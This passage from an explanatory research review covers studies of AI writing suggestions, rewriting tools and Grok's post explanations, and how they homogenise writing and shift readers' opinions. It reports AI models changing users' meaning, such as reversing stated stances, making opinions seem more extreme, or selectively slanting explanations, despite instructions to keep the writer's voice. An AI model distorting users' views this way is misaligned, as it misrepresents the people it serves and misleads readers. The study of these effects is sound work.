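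According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He gave one of the first demonstrations that AI can make people's writing more alike. In 2023, they compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. Padmakumar and He traced this mainly to the sentences InstructGPT contributed. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied. This finding doesn't fit well with the idea that suggestions change what writers think of, although InstructGPT, unlike the assistants in the social media experiment, wasn't pushing one side.

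*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found that ideas were less diverse when people worked with AI, by an average of 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but it is based on only six results from 1,017 participants, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

There is also evidence that seeing AI-written ideas can make a group's own ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), some participants saw many AI-written ideas before submitting one of their own. Two ideas from this group differed more from each other than two from a control group about 63% to 66% of the time. That could happen if AI tools suggest ideas people wouldn't have had, and if different people see different ones.

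### Indian essays with American suggestions

Suggestions can also favour some cultures' ideas over others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them got inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had not been instructed to favour any culture. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

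The average similarity between Indian and US essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). With suggestions, Indian writers moved further toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) than Americans moved toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess which country a writer came from. Its accuracy on the emails, which name no dishes or festivals, fell from 83% without suggestions to 60% with them, so the suggestions apparently affected style as well as subject matter.

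One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who received suggestions, wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival.

It is much less clear whether anyone's preferences changed. None of the 24 Indian participants without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with three of the 36 with suggestions, but all three would fall in the larger group about a fifth of the time even if suggestions had no effect. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity GPT-4o proposed. The similarity scores are also less certain than they look, because the researchers' statistical test treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they come from just 118 people. Suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian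 participant's essay, so much of the convergence could come from similarities among GPT-4o's own suggestions.

Participants benefited from the suggestions by finishing sooner, Indians by 35% and Americans by 30%. These gains were far larger than the 7.5% in the social media experiment, perhaps because these participants accepted more text and had shorter suggestions to read. Indian writers also repeated fewer words with suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as another step towards American style, but some writers may have welcomed the change.

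### Who has the idea first

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated help with ideas from help with wording. They asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as watching the worst film they had ever seen, and to explain each one. Some worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group had to invent the metaphor themselves before GPT-4o offered explanations for it. The researchers then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of all the others on the same subject:

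| Average similarity of metaphors | No AI | AI offers metaphors | AI explains the writer's metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors were more alike when GPT-4o supplied them than when people wrote without AI. When GPT-4o only helped explain the metaphors, they were slightly more alike, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, the writing within both AI-assisted groups was more alike than in the group without AI. GPT-4o evidently made the wording more uniform even where the ideas remained varied.

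Dong and Yakura also had language models write metaphors in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the most varied set, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only about 75% of the diversity of the metaphors people wrote unaided. People who all draw on one model's ideas are therefore choosing from a narrower range than the group would produce without it.

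Individual writers still have a reason to accept the help, because it may improve their metaphors. Raters who didn't know which metaphors involved AI scored those from the group given suggested metaphors 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation. Native speakers' metaphors also scored about 5 points higher for novelty and surprise. The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares hundreds of metaphors. However, the study is a preprint about metaphors, and people may be less willing to borrow an opinion than a metaphor.

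It may also help to think before consulting the assistant. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people list arguments for a claim about health. People who had to write three ideas of their own before using GPT-4 produced more ideas than those who could use it from the start, and their ideas were less similar to GPT-4's. Part of this result comes from the study's design, because GPT-4 could not have influenced the three ideas people had already saved.

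Writers can also consult more than one assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote short essays alone, with feedback from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, or with feedback from both in different roles. For instance, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity of the ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essays in both assisted groups scored higher for quality than unaided ones, but GPT-5.2 graded them and had also given some of the feedback.

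The rise with one assistant was small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). The difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays. Kumar and colleagues introduced the second model and the separate roles together, so if two assistants do preserve variety, either change or both could be the reason. People with two assistants were the most likely to say they felt overwhelmed or confused while writing.

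## AI rewriting and how readers see the writer

Unlike an inline suggestion, a rewriting tool usually starts from an opinion the writer already holds, so it may have more effect on readers, who judge the writer by the rewritten text. To measure how rewriting distorts readers' impressions of the writer, Röttger and colleagues had readers rate paragraphs one at a time, then compared the ratings of two paragraphs by the same writer.

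### Two paragraphs from each writer

The researchers recruited 1,501 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100 that included as many clearly left-wing propositions as clearly right-wing ones. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

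An AI model then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all widely available when the study began in June 2025. Writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Another 10,017 UK adults rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's political stance, personality, emotions and likely background. Each reader rated ten paragraphs, and the researchers did not mention AI.

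Both paragraphs came from the same person and concerned the same proposition, so differences between AI users and other people cannot affect the comparison. For example, if readers think a graduate wrote one paragraph but not the other, the writer's education cannot explain the difference.

In their main analysis, the researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI version. Including these cases did not change the conclusions. However, the unaided paragraphs came from paid participants with nothing at stake. Someone writing to their MP might take more care, which could make the difference smaller.

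### More confident and more extreme

Röttger and colleagues found significant differences on all 29 attributes. These are some of the changes on the 100-point scales:

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
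| Angry | −3.7 |

Each figure is an average marginal effect, which is the difference between the predicted ratings with and without AI, averaged over every case. Ratings cannot go below 0 or above 100, so the researchers used a statistical model in which the same influence moves a rating less when it is already near either end of the scale. For example, an influence that raises a rating from 50 to 60 would raise a rating of 80 to only about 86. The average marginal effect for these two ratings would be about 8 points.

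Dividing the 7.8-point change in confidence by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a d of about 0.35. If ratings of extremity vary about as much, the change in extremity has a d of about 0.2. So the AI model made the average writer seem somewhat more firmly on one side, but it did not make moderates seem radical.

Education and income had ordered categories, so the researchers instead reported odds ratios of 5.3 for education and 4.4 for income. If a reader had a 30% chance of guessing that the writer of an unaided paragraph went to university, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise that chance to about 69% for the AI-assisted paragraph. The odds of readers taking the writer for a native English speaker were also about four times as high for AI-assisted paragraphs.

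The increase in extremity seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. Their participants could ask the chatbot to answer an open question for them, while the models in the UK study always received the writer's opinion in some form. Models might produce neutral text unless they are given an opinion to argue for, but neither study tested this explanation.

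The direction may also depend on the opinion. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports how often nine models preserved a writer's initial stance, using five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Choosing at random would preserve it 20% of the time. Eight of the nine models scored below 30% for at least one stance, though many did well on others. GPT-4.1, for example, did poorly on "disagree". The measure is strict, because it counts a move from "disagree" to "disagree strongly" as a failure, just like a change of sides.

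In the UK study, the three models had very similar effects. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average change, ignoring its direction, was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. Röttger and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on people's preferences, but they did not test the idea by comparing models trained in different ways.

### When the writer has already finished a draft

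A model that receives only a number has to invent the reasons, so it is no surprise that its paragraph gives a different impression of the writer. Röttger and colleagues could test whether the distortion disappeared when the model had more to work from:

| What the AI model received | Average change across 20 attributes, in points |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
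| Full paragraph, with an instruction to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with an instruction to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

Giving the AI the writer's reasons made almost no difference, but giving it the writer's wording roughly halved the distortion. This suggests that readers form much of their impression from how a paragraph is phrased. The remaining change was still about 5 or 6 points, although the writer had already said everything they wanted to say.

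Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI models changed the meaning of essays after an even narrower request, to correct only the grammar. They asked three models to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Given the grammar request, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This made the student seem more certain that America wasn't ready, and more in favor of adopting the cars eventually.

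The researchers chose that example as an illustration, but they also measured changes across the essays. When asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students revising their own essays typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. Without words like "I" and "my", an opinion can read like a general truth.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50%. This is compatible with the earlier findings if rewriting keeps a text's subject and main claims but changes how certain they sound. For a political opinion, that may be enough to change what readers think the writer believes.

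### Why writers started to look alike

Readers also formed more similar impressions of different writers when the writers used AI. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less than ratings of unaided ones.

Röttger and colleagues found that this happened partly because AI changed readers' impressions of weaker writers more than of stronger ones. Writers whose own words made them seem less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who seemed more confident than 90% gained only 2.6.

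Some of that difference could be regression to the mean. About ten people rated each paragraph, and a paragraph can score lowest partly because its readers happened to be harsh. Another paragraph by the same writer, rated by different readers, would tend to score higher even without AI. The 18.3-point gain therefore probably overstates what AI did for these writers. But regression to the mean would not explain why the ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less overall.

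If writers seem more alike, someone with a good argument but little practice in writing might get a fairer hearing. But readers also use writing to judge things such as how much someone knows, and Röttger and colleagues warn that it becomes less useful for this if everyone seems similarly well informed. They suggest that employers may already be relying less on written applications for this reason.

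### Writers approved paragraphs with effects they disliked

Writers could correct the AI paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them, usually very lightly. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in 21%. Convenience probably doesn't explain why they favored the AI paragraphs, because they had already written their own.

The researchers also asked writers whether they would be okay with AI changing how they came across, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Making their writing seem clearer scored 80.8, but making their political opinions seem more extreme scored only 35.0. Yet the paragraphs they approved did, on average, make their political opinions seem more extreme.

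The writers may not have been inconsistent. An average shift of 4.5 points is easy to measure across thousands of paragraphs but hard to see in one, especially for a writer who knows what they meant. They may also have accepted the shift in exchange for a clearer paragraph. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

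Writers' approval is also weak evidence that the text was faithful to what they meant. Bhat and colleagues found that writers often kept a suggestion because they agreed with it, even if they had not planned to say it. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy chatbot users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were about as satisfied with them.

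People can fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, an effect called choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked participants to explain their ratings. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just stated. People with stronger opinions about a statement were more likely to notice, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale.

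Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. People also miss switches between AI texts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and sometimes presented the one they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 switches.

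People who don't notice that their answers were altered may still sense that something is wrong. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that participants were less confident in altered answers even when they did not notice the change. Their voting intentions did not change.

The comparison with AI writing has limits. Participants in these experiments thought they were seeing their own answers, whereas the UK writers knew that an AI model had written the paragraph and were told to correct it, so they were probably more alert. But if people can overlook a complete reversal of their opinion, they could easily overlook a slightly stronger version of it.

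### Effects on trust and readers' opinions

Misjudging a writer may not change how readers treat that writer or what they themselves think. Röttger and colleagues therefore ran two further studies with 8,798 new readers to test whether the AI-assisted paragraphs affected trust and opinions.

The researchers started with the paragraphs that AI models had written from bullet points, and left out those that writers had liked less than their own. For each remaining pair of AI and writer paragraphs, they measured distortion by averaging the size of the difference in readers' earlier ratings across 20 attributes. They then selected the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

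In the trust study, 802 readers played a game with real money. Before each of four rounds, they read a paragraph and received 20p, and they could give any part of the money to the paragraph's author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they gave and decide how much to return, so giving more meant trusting the author more. In reality, the researchers paid back 1.5 times whatever the readers gave.

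The other 7,996 readers took part in the persuasion study. They rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, read a paragraph about it and rated their agreement again. They did this for four paragraphs from the selected pairs and for one about an unrelated subject, such as lighthouses. The researchers counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the paragraph argued for.

| Advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs over unaided ones | All selected pairs | Least distortion | Most distortion |
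|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author, out of 20p | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra movement in readers' agreement, out of 100 | 1.41 points | No significant difference | 2.87 points |

These effects are small for each person. With a standard deviation of 25, extra movements of 1.41 and 2.87 points would give a d of about 0.06 and 0.11. But they are differences between AI-assisted and unaided text, so they add to whatever persuasive effect the writer's own paragraph had. The persuasion result also shows that a rewritten paragraph can shift the opinions of people who never used the tool, even if the writer's own opinion hasn't changed.

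Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from AI that distorts, not from AI assistance as such. Their data do not fully establish this, because they did not randomly assign how much each paragraph was distorted. AI changed readers' impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, and gains in clarity and informativeness count towards the distortion score. The most distorted rewrites therefore probably included many poor paragraphs that AI had made much clearer and more informative. Readers may have found these rewrites more persuasive simply because they were better written.

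A fairer test would have AI rewrite one human paragraph in two versions of similar quality, one that preserved the writer's apparent stance and one that made it more extreme. If readers' opinions shifted more after the more extreme version, the difference in stance between the versions would be responsible.

The figures may not apply to someone who asks for a light rewrite, either. All the selected AI paragraphs were written from bullet points, which produced about twice as much distortion as full drafts in the main study. The averages in the table's first column combine equal numbers of the most and least distorted pairs and leave out those in between.

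Readers in both studies did not know AI was involved. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants rated a fictitious author less trustworthy and less competent after learning AI had written the text, so the extra trust might shrink or reverse if readers knew. The extra trust may also be limited to certain kinds of writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no significant difference in how trustworthy readers found AI-altered and human-written posts, although the altered ones were about 42% longer on average. Those readers rated trustworthiness in a survey instead of risking money, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

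### Could AI express an opinion better than its owner?

Among writers who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. This was about a third of all cases. People often know what they think but struggle to put it into words, and a paragraph written without AI can mislead readers by leaving out the writer's best reason or sounding more hesitant than the writer is.

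Röttger and colleagues measure distortion by comparing readers' impressions from the AI paragraph with those from the writer's own paragraph. But the writer's own paragraph may not represent the writer's opinion accurately, so an AI tool that cleared up every misunderstanding would also count as distorting. This is a serious objection to calling every difference a distortion.

To tell whether an AI rewrite clarifies or distorts a writer's opinion, researchers need a measure of that opinion that comes from neither text. Suppose Ana privately rates her support for the bike lane at 40 out of 100, and people who read her own post guess 48. A rewrite that leads readers to guess 42 has made her opinion clearer, while one that leads them to guess 25 has distorted it. Both rewrites make her seem more opposed to the lane than her own post did, so researchers can't tell them apart by the direction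 of the change alone.

Röttger and colleagues asked writers and readers some of the same questions, such as how confident the writer was, and found that readers' impressions became less accurate with AI. This is the best evidence that the changes were not simply clarification, but it depends on writers and readers using the scales in the same way. If modest writers give themselves low scores, for example, an AI paragraph that makes them seem more confident will look less accurate even if it conveys their confidence well. Readers may also have understood some writers better, even though accuracy fell overall.

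Clearer wording may make an opinion seem more extreme. Readers who thought a writer was extreme also tended to find them clear (a correlation of 0.52) and confident (0.60). When the researchers selected AI drafts that made writers seem less extreme, the writers also seemed less clear and confident. So Ana might have to choose between a vague post that makes her sound moderate and a clear one that makes her sound more opposed than she is.

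Before Ana sees the AI version, researchers could mix the claims it adds to her notes with claims from other people's posts and ask whether she agrees with each one. If she already agrees that the lane would hurt local shops, the tool has added an opinion she held but had left out. If she agrees only after reading the AI version, it may have changed her mind.

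## Rewritten posts and AI explanations on social networks

In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions only slightly further than unaided ones. But readers on a social network also write. If Ana's neighbour becomes a little less keen on the bike lane after reading her rewritten post, and then has the same tool polish his reply, the next reader is exposed to both shifts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such small shifts could add up. The study measured how AI models change the text of posts, then used a simulation to estimate how those changes might affect people's opinions. It did not survey any writers or readers.

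### How rewriting changed the posts

The researchers asked nine AI models to improve tweets from 2016 on six topics, including feminism and climate change. They also had the models turn one-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and school uniforms, into posts. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. The models came from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, and anyone can download most of them.

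To score each text, the researchers converted it into an embedding. For every topic, they averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and of those labelled "against", which gave them two reference points. A text's score depends on which reference it is closer to:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the text's cosine similarities to the "in favour" and "against" references, and T is a constant the researchers fitted to a small set of labelled texts. A score near 1 means the text is almost certainly in favour, and near 0 almost certainly against. The researchers combined five such classifiers, which together identified the right side for 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the arguments.

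Rewriting sometimes moved a post to the other side. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the nine models:

| Topic | "In favour" became "against" | "Against" became "in favour" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.3–4% | 17–61% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 0.6–6% | 15–57% |
| Abortion (arguments) | 2–4% | 18–44% |
| Gun control | 0.2–3% | 15–37% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.8–2% | 15–33% |
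| Death penalty | 11–23% | 0.3–2% |
| Atheism | 2–19% | 1–4% |
| Donald Trump | 3–10% | 4–12% |

The main analysis left out these reversals and measured smaller changes, in which a post stayed on the same side. Reversals were more common on the topics where the smaller changes showed a clear slant, and they mostly went in the direction of that slant.

The drift occurred even though every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The instruction may have reduced the drift, but Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test requests without it. Some requests also asked for a more engaging post, which may be hard to write without changing the meaning a little.

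### Slant, clarity or a friendlier tone?

The score measures how confidently the classifiers assign a text to one side, not how strongly the writer feels. If a post has similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 to the two references, and T is 0.05, its score is 0.73. If a rewrite states the same opinion more plainly and raises the first similarity to 0.64, the score rises to 0.86. In one of the paper's examples, someone complained in a tweet with the hashtag #feminist that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". A Llama model from Meta turned this into a proud statement about being "a vocal advocate for equality", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The rewrite may be more feminist or just easier to recognise as feminist.

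Clearer wording should push posts on both sides further apart, though, so it would not explain why the reversals went mostly in one direction. Classifier errors might explain some of the reversals. The classifiers put about 18% of the human tweets on feminism on the wrong side, and if a rewrite made one of those tweets clear enough to classify correctly, it would count as a reversal. Such errors are unlikely to account for the highest reversal rate, 61%. The researchers did not check the classifiers against human judgements of the AI-written posts.

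Some reversals are obvious without a classifier. One tweet mocked the United Nations for finding it alarming that ice cracks in summer, and ended with #climatechangehoax. A Mistral model took the sarcasm literally and rewrote the tweet as a worried post about Arctic ice with #ClimateAction. Another rewrite changed #AbortionIsMurder to #ProChoice.

Part of the drift could come from tone. Readers in the UK study found writers more optimistic and less angry when AI had written their paragraphs, and it may be hard to make a hostile tweet about feminism sound friendly without changing its point. The researchers' score does respond to political slant. When they told one of Google's models that it supported conservative or liberal views, its rewrites moved in the expected direction, most clearly for Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. But this test didn't measure how much of the drift was political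 when the model had no such instruction.

### One instruction in Grok's explanations

An AI tool can also affect how people read a post without changing the post. On X, formerly Twitter, users can press "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, the platform's AI model. X has published the instructions behind this feature, which let Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstruct it.

The researchers chose 78 tweets about abortion that were still online, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They sent each tweet to Grok five times, using X's instructions and letting it search the web. Grok returned three single-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

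For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's claims supported the tweet's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, most supported the tweet's side and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated claims about the same tweet, Grok supported pro-life tweets an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice tweets (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

The researchers then ran the same tweets again, each time leaving out one of X's four guidelines for a good response. One guideline asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions). Without it, the gap in support shrank by about 20 points, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The tweets hadn't changed, so this drop can't be due to differences between them, such as whether the pro-life tweets mentioned more events that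 Grok could confirm in a web search.

The guideline does not mention abortion and tells Grok to "remain objective", so whoever wrote it may not have expected this effect. Perhaps Grok's output treats the pro-choice position as mainstream, but the researchers did not test why the guideline favoured one side.

A true claim could also count as support. One example the researchers gave GPT-5.4 of a claim "for" abortion was a review's finding that a fetus probably can't feel pain until after the sixth month. The experiment therefore measured which claims Grok selected, not whether they were accurate. It relied on another AI model's labels and covered only one topic, so it's unclear whether the same guideline would create a slant on other topics, such as immigration.

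### From changed posts to changed opinions

To estimate the effect on opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a type of mathematical model called opinion dynamics. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 version, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of other people's. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 version, people also stay partly attached to their initial opinion. Researchers have since used such models to study book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

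Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI tool that changes the opinions people express:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0) + λᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is that person's initial opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to person j. The function f turns j's opinion into the one that j's rewritten post expresses. The weight λᵢ sets how much i relies on other people's posts. (The paper uses λ for the opposite weight, the one on the initial opinion.)

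A simple illustration shows how a slant can accumulate. Suppose everyone on Ana's street starts at 0.50, gives a weight of 0.8 to neighbours' posts and uses a tool that shifts every post up by b = 0.02. In the first round, everyone reads posts at 0.52, so their new opinion is

0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516

They write from this new opinion, and the tool shifts their posts to 0.536. After reading these, they move to about 0.529. Each step is smaller than the last because their initial opinion keeps pulling them back. Opinions eventually settle at a distance of

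λb / (1 − λ) = (0.8 × 0.02) / 0.2 = 0.08

from the start, or four times the shift in a single post. If people gave equal weight to their initial opinion and their neighbours' posts, the total would be only 0.02. In DeGroot's model, where nothing pulls people back, a constant shift would move opinions all the way to the end of the scale.

The simulation used real networks instead of Ana's street. The main results come from a Twitter dataset of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. The users' opinions were simulated. In the main setting, the researchers randomly gave 40% of users an initial opinion around 0.75 and the rest one around 0.25. On average, users gave a weight of 0.7 to other people's posts.

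The researchers then randomly chose 60% of users to be AI users, who had Google's Gemma 3 12B rewrite every post. They estimated f separately for each topic from the scores of human texts and their rewritten versions. For instance, if rewriting typically moved texts from near 0.4 to near 0.5, the simulation moved an opinion of 0.4 by about the same amount. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times with different random choices.

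On abortion, the average opinion started on the "against" side and stayed there when nobody used AI. The average became more favourable as more people used AI. Across topics, the average moved further when Gemma's rewrites had a stronger slant. Depending on the topic and settings, the long-run shift was up to about nine times the average change that rewriting would make to users' initial opinions. The shift was largest when users were almost evenly split and Gemma's rewrites favoured the smaller side.

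The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), which announced the study, says that the rewriting tools "can subtly steer public opinion". The researchers measured how the tools changed real posts, but they only simulated the changes in opinion, using users who followed the equation above. The size of the simulated changes depends mainly on how many people use AI, whether their tools lean the same way and how easily readers change their minds.

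### How many people use the tools

If only some people on Ana's street use the tool, the average post shifts by less. With the same shift of 0.02 per rewritten post, the illustration gives these long-run changes in opinion:

| People using the tool | Weight on neighbours' posts: 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 60% | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

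The simulation's main setting of 60% is high for a platform's own writing tool. Shibu (2025) reported in *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought* that few LinkedIn members used the site's tool for polishing posts, because they didn't want to sound like AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn is replacing a post-enhancing tool with a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone.

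But people can also paste in text from a chatbot. Tubefilter (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram that 41% of long-form LinkedIn posts and 30% of comments from April to June 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI-detection software, and a few very active accounts could have produced many of the posts. The simulation assumes that posts begin as a person's draft, and the estimate doesn't show how many did.

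The simulation also assumes that AI users publish every rewrite without correcting it. The UK writers edited only 23% of their AI paragraphs, so many small shifts would probably go uncorrected. But most people would notice if a rewrite changed their #AbortionIsMurder to #ProChoice.

### Whether the shifts point the same way

A slant accumulates only if different people's tools mostly lean in the same direction. The nine models often did, perhaps because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways, but the strength of the slant varied. Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the simulations, reversed 61% of the tweets against feminism, the highest rate of the nine, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna reversed 19%. A simulation using gpt-5.6-luna might have produced much smaller shifts.

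Writing and reading features can also slant in opposite directions. Most models' rewrites moved posts about abortion towards the pro-choice side, while Grok's explanations favoured the pro-life side. Someone who used both features might experience little overall slant.

Even a single tool doesn't move every opinion by the same amount. The researchers also analysed a simpler case, in which the tool pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, ν:

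f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The value m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives. If everyone gives the same weight λ to other people's posts and all users have the same total influence, the average opinion shifts by

λB / (1 − mλ)

where B is the average change that the tool would make to people's initial opinions. Suppose Ana's neighbours again start at 0.50 and λ is 0.8. A tool with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.70 first moves their posts to 0.52, but their opinions settle at about 0.557, compared with 0.58 under a constant shift. With m = 0.5 and ν = 0.54, their posts also start at 0.52, but their opinions settle at only about 0.527. The pull weakens as people approach the fixed point. Researchers therefore can't predict the long-run effect from the average change in a post alone. They also need to know how the tool treats people who have already moved.

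### How easily readers change their minds

Readers' resistance matters at least as much. If the shift were constant and everyone used the tool, the main setting, in which users give posts a weight of 0.7, would multiply the shift by about 2.3. A weight of 0.9 would multiply it by nine. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a range of weights but did not measure how much weight real users give to posts. People also form opinions from their own experience, conversations at home and the news, which would dilute the influence of rewritten posts unless the same AI tools slanted those sources too.

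In the equation, people also average whatever they read, even opinions they strongly disagree with. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's 2002 model, people respond only to opinions fairly close to their own. A small shift might then still influence people who nearly agree, while people on the other side would ignore it. The simulated readers also accept a rewritten post as the writer's real opinion, although actual readers who know AI was involved may trust it less.

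The researchers tested one version in which AI use and users' attachment to their initial opinions changed over time. Users with stronger opinions were less likely to use AI, and those who saw posts far from their initial opinion became less attached to it. The average opinion moved further in the direction of the slant when strong opinions discouraged AI use more and when disagreement weakened attachment less. With fixed settings, the shift instead grew with more AI use and less attachment. The difference may be because rewriting moves posts near the middle most, so who uses AI matters more than how many people do.

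Nobody in the simulation follows or unfollows anyone, either. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) considers how changing people's messages with AI might affect whom they interact with later. If friendlier posts kept people with different opinions in contact, a slant in those posts could reach readers who would otherwise have stopped reading, but those readers would also see more arguments from the other side.

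A platform could test the simulation's predictions by offering a rewriting tool in some randomly chosen communities but not in others, then surveying members of both several months later. Assigning the tool to individuals would work less well, because people without it would still read posts by people who had it. The survey would need to include members who never used the tool, since the simulation predicts that their opinions would shift too.

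## AI summaries and search answers

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok's explanations of abortion posts and found that the slant came from which claims Grok included. Every summary requires this kind of choice because it must be shorter than its source, so a summary can change a reader's opinion even if every sentence in it is true.

### Three points out of ten

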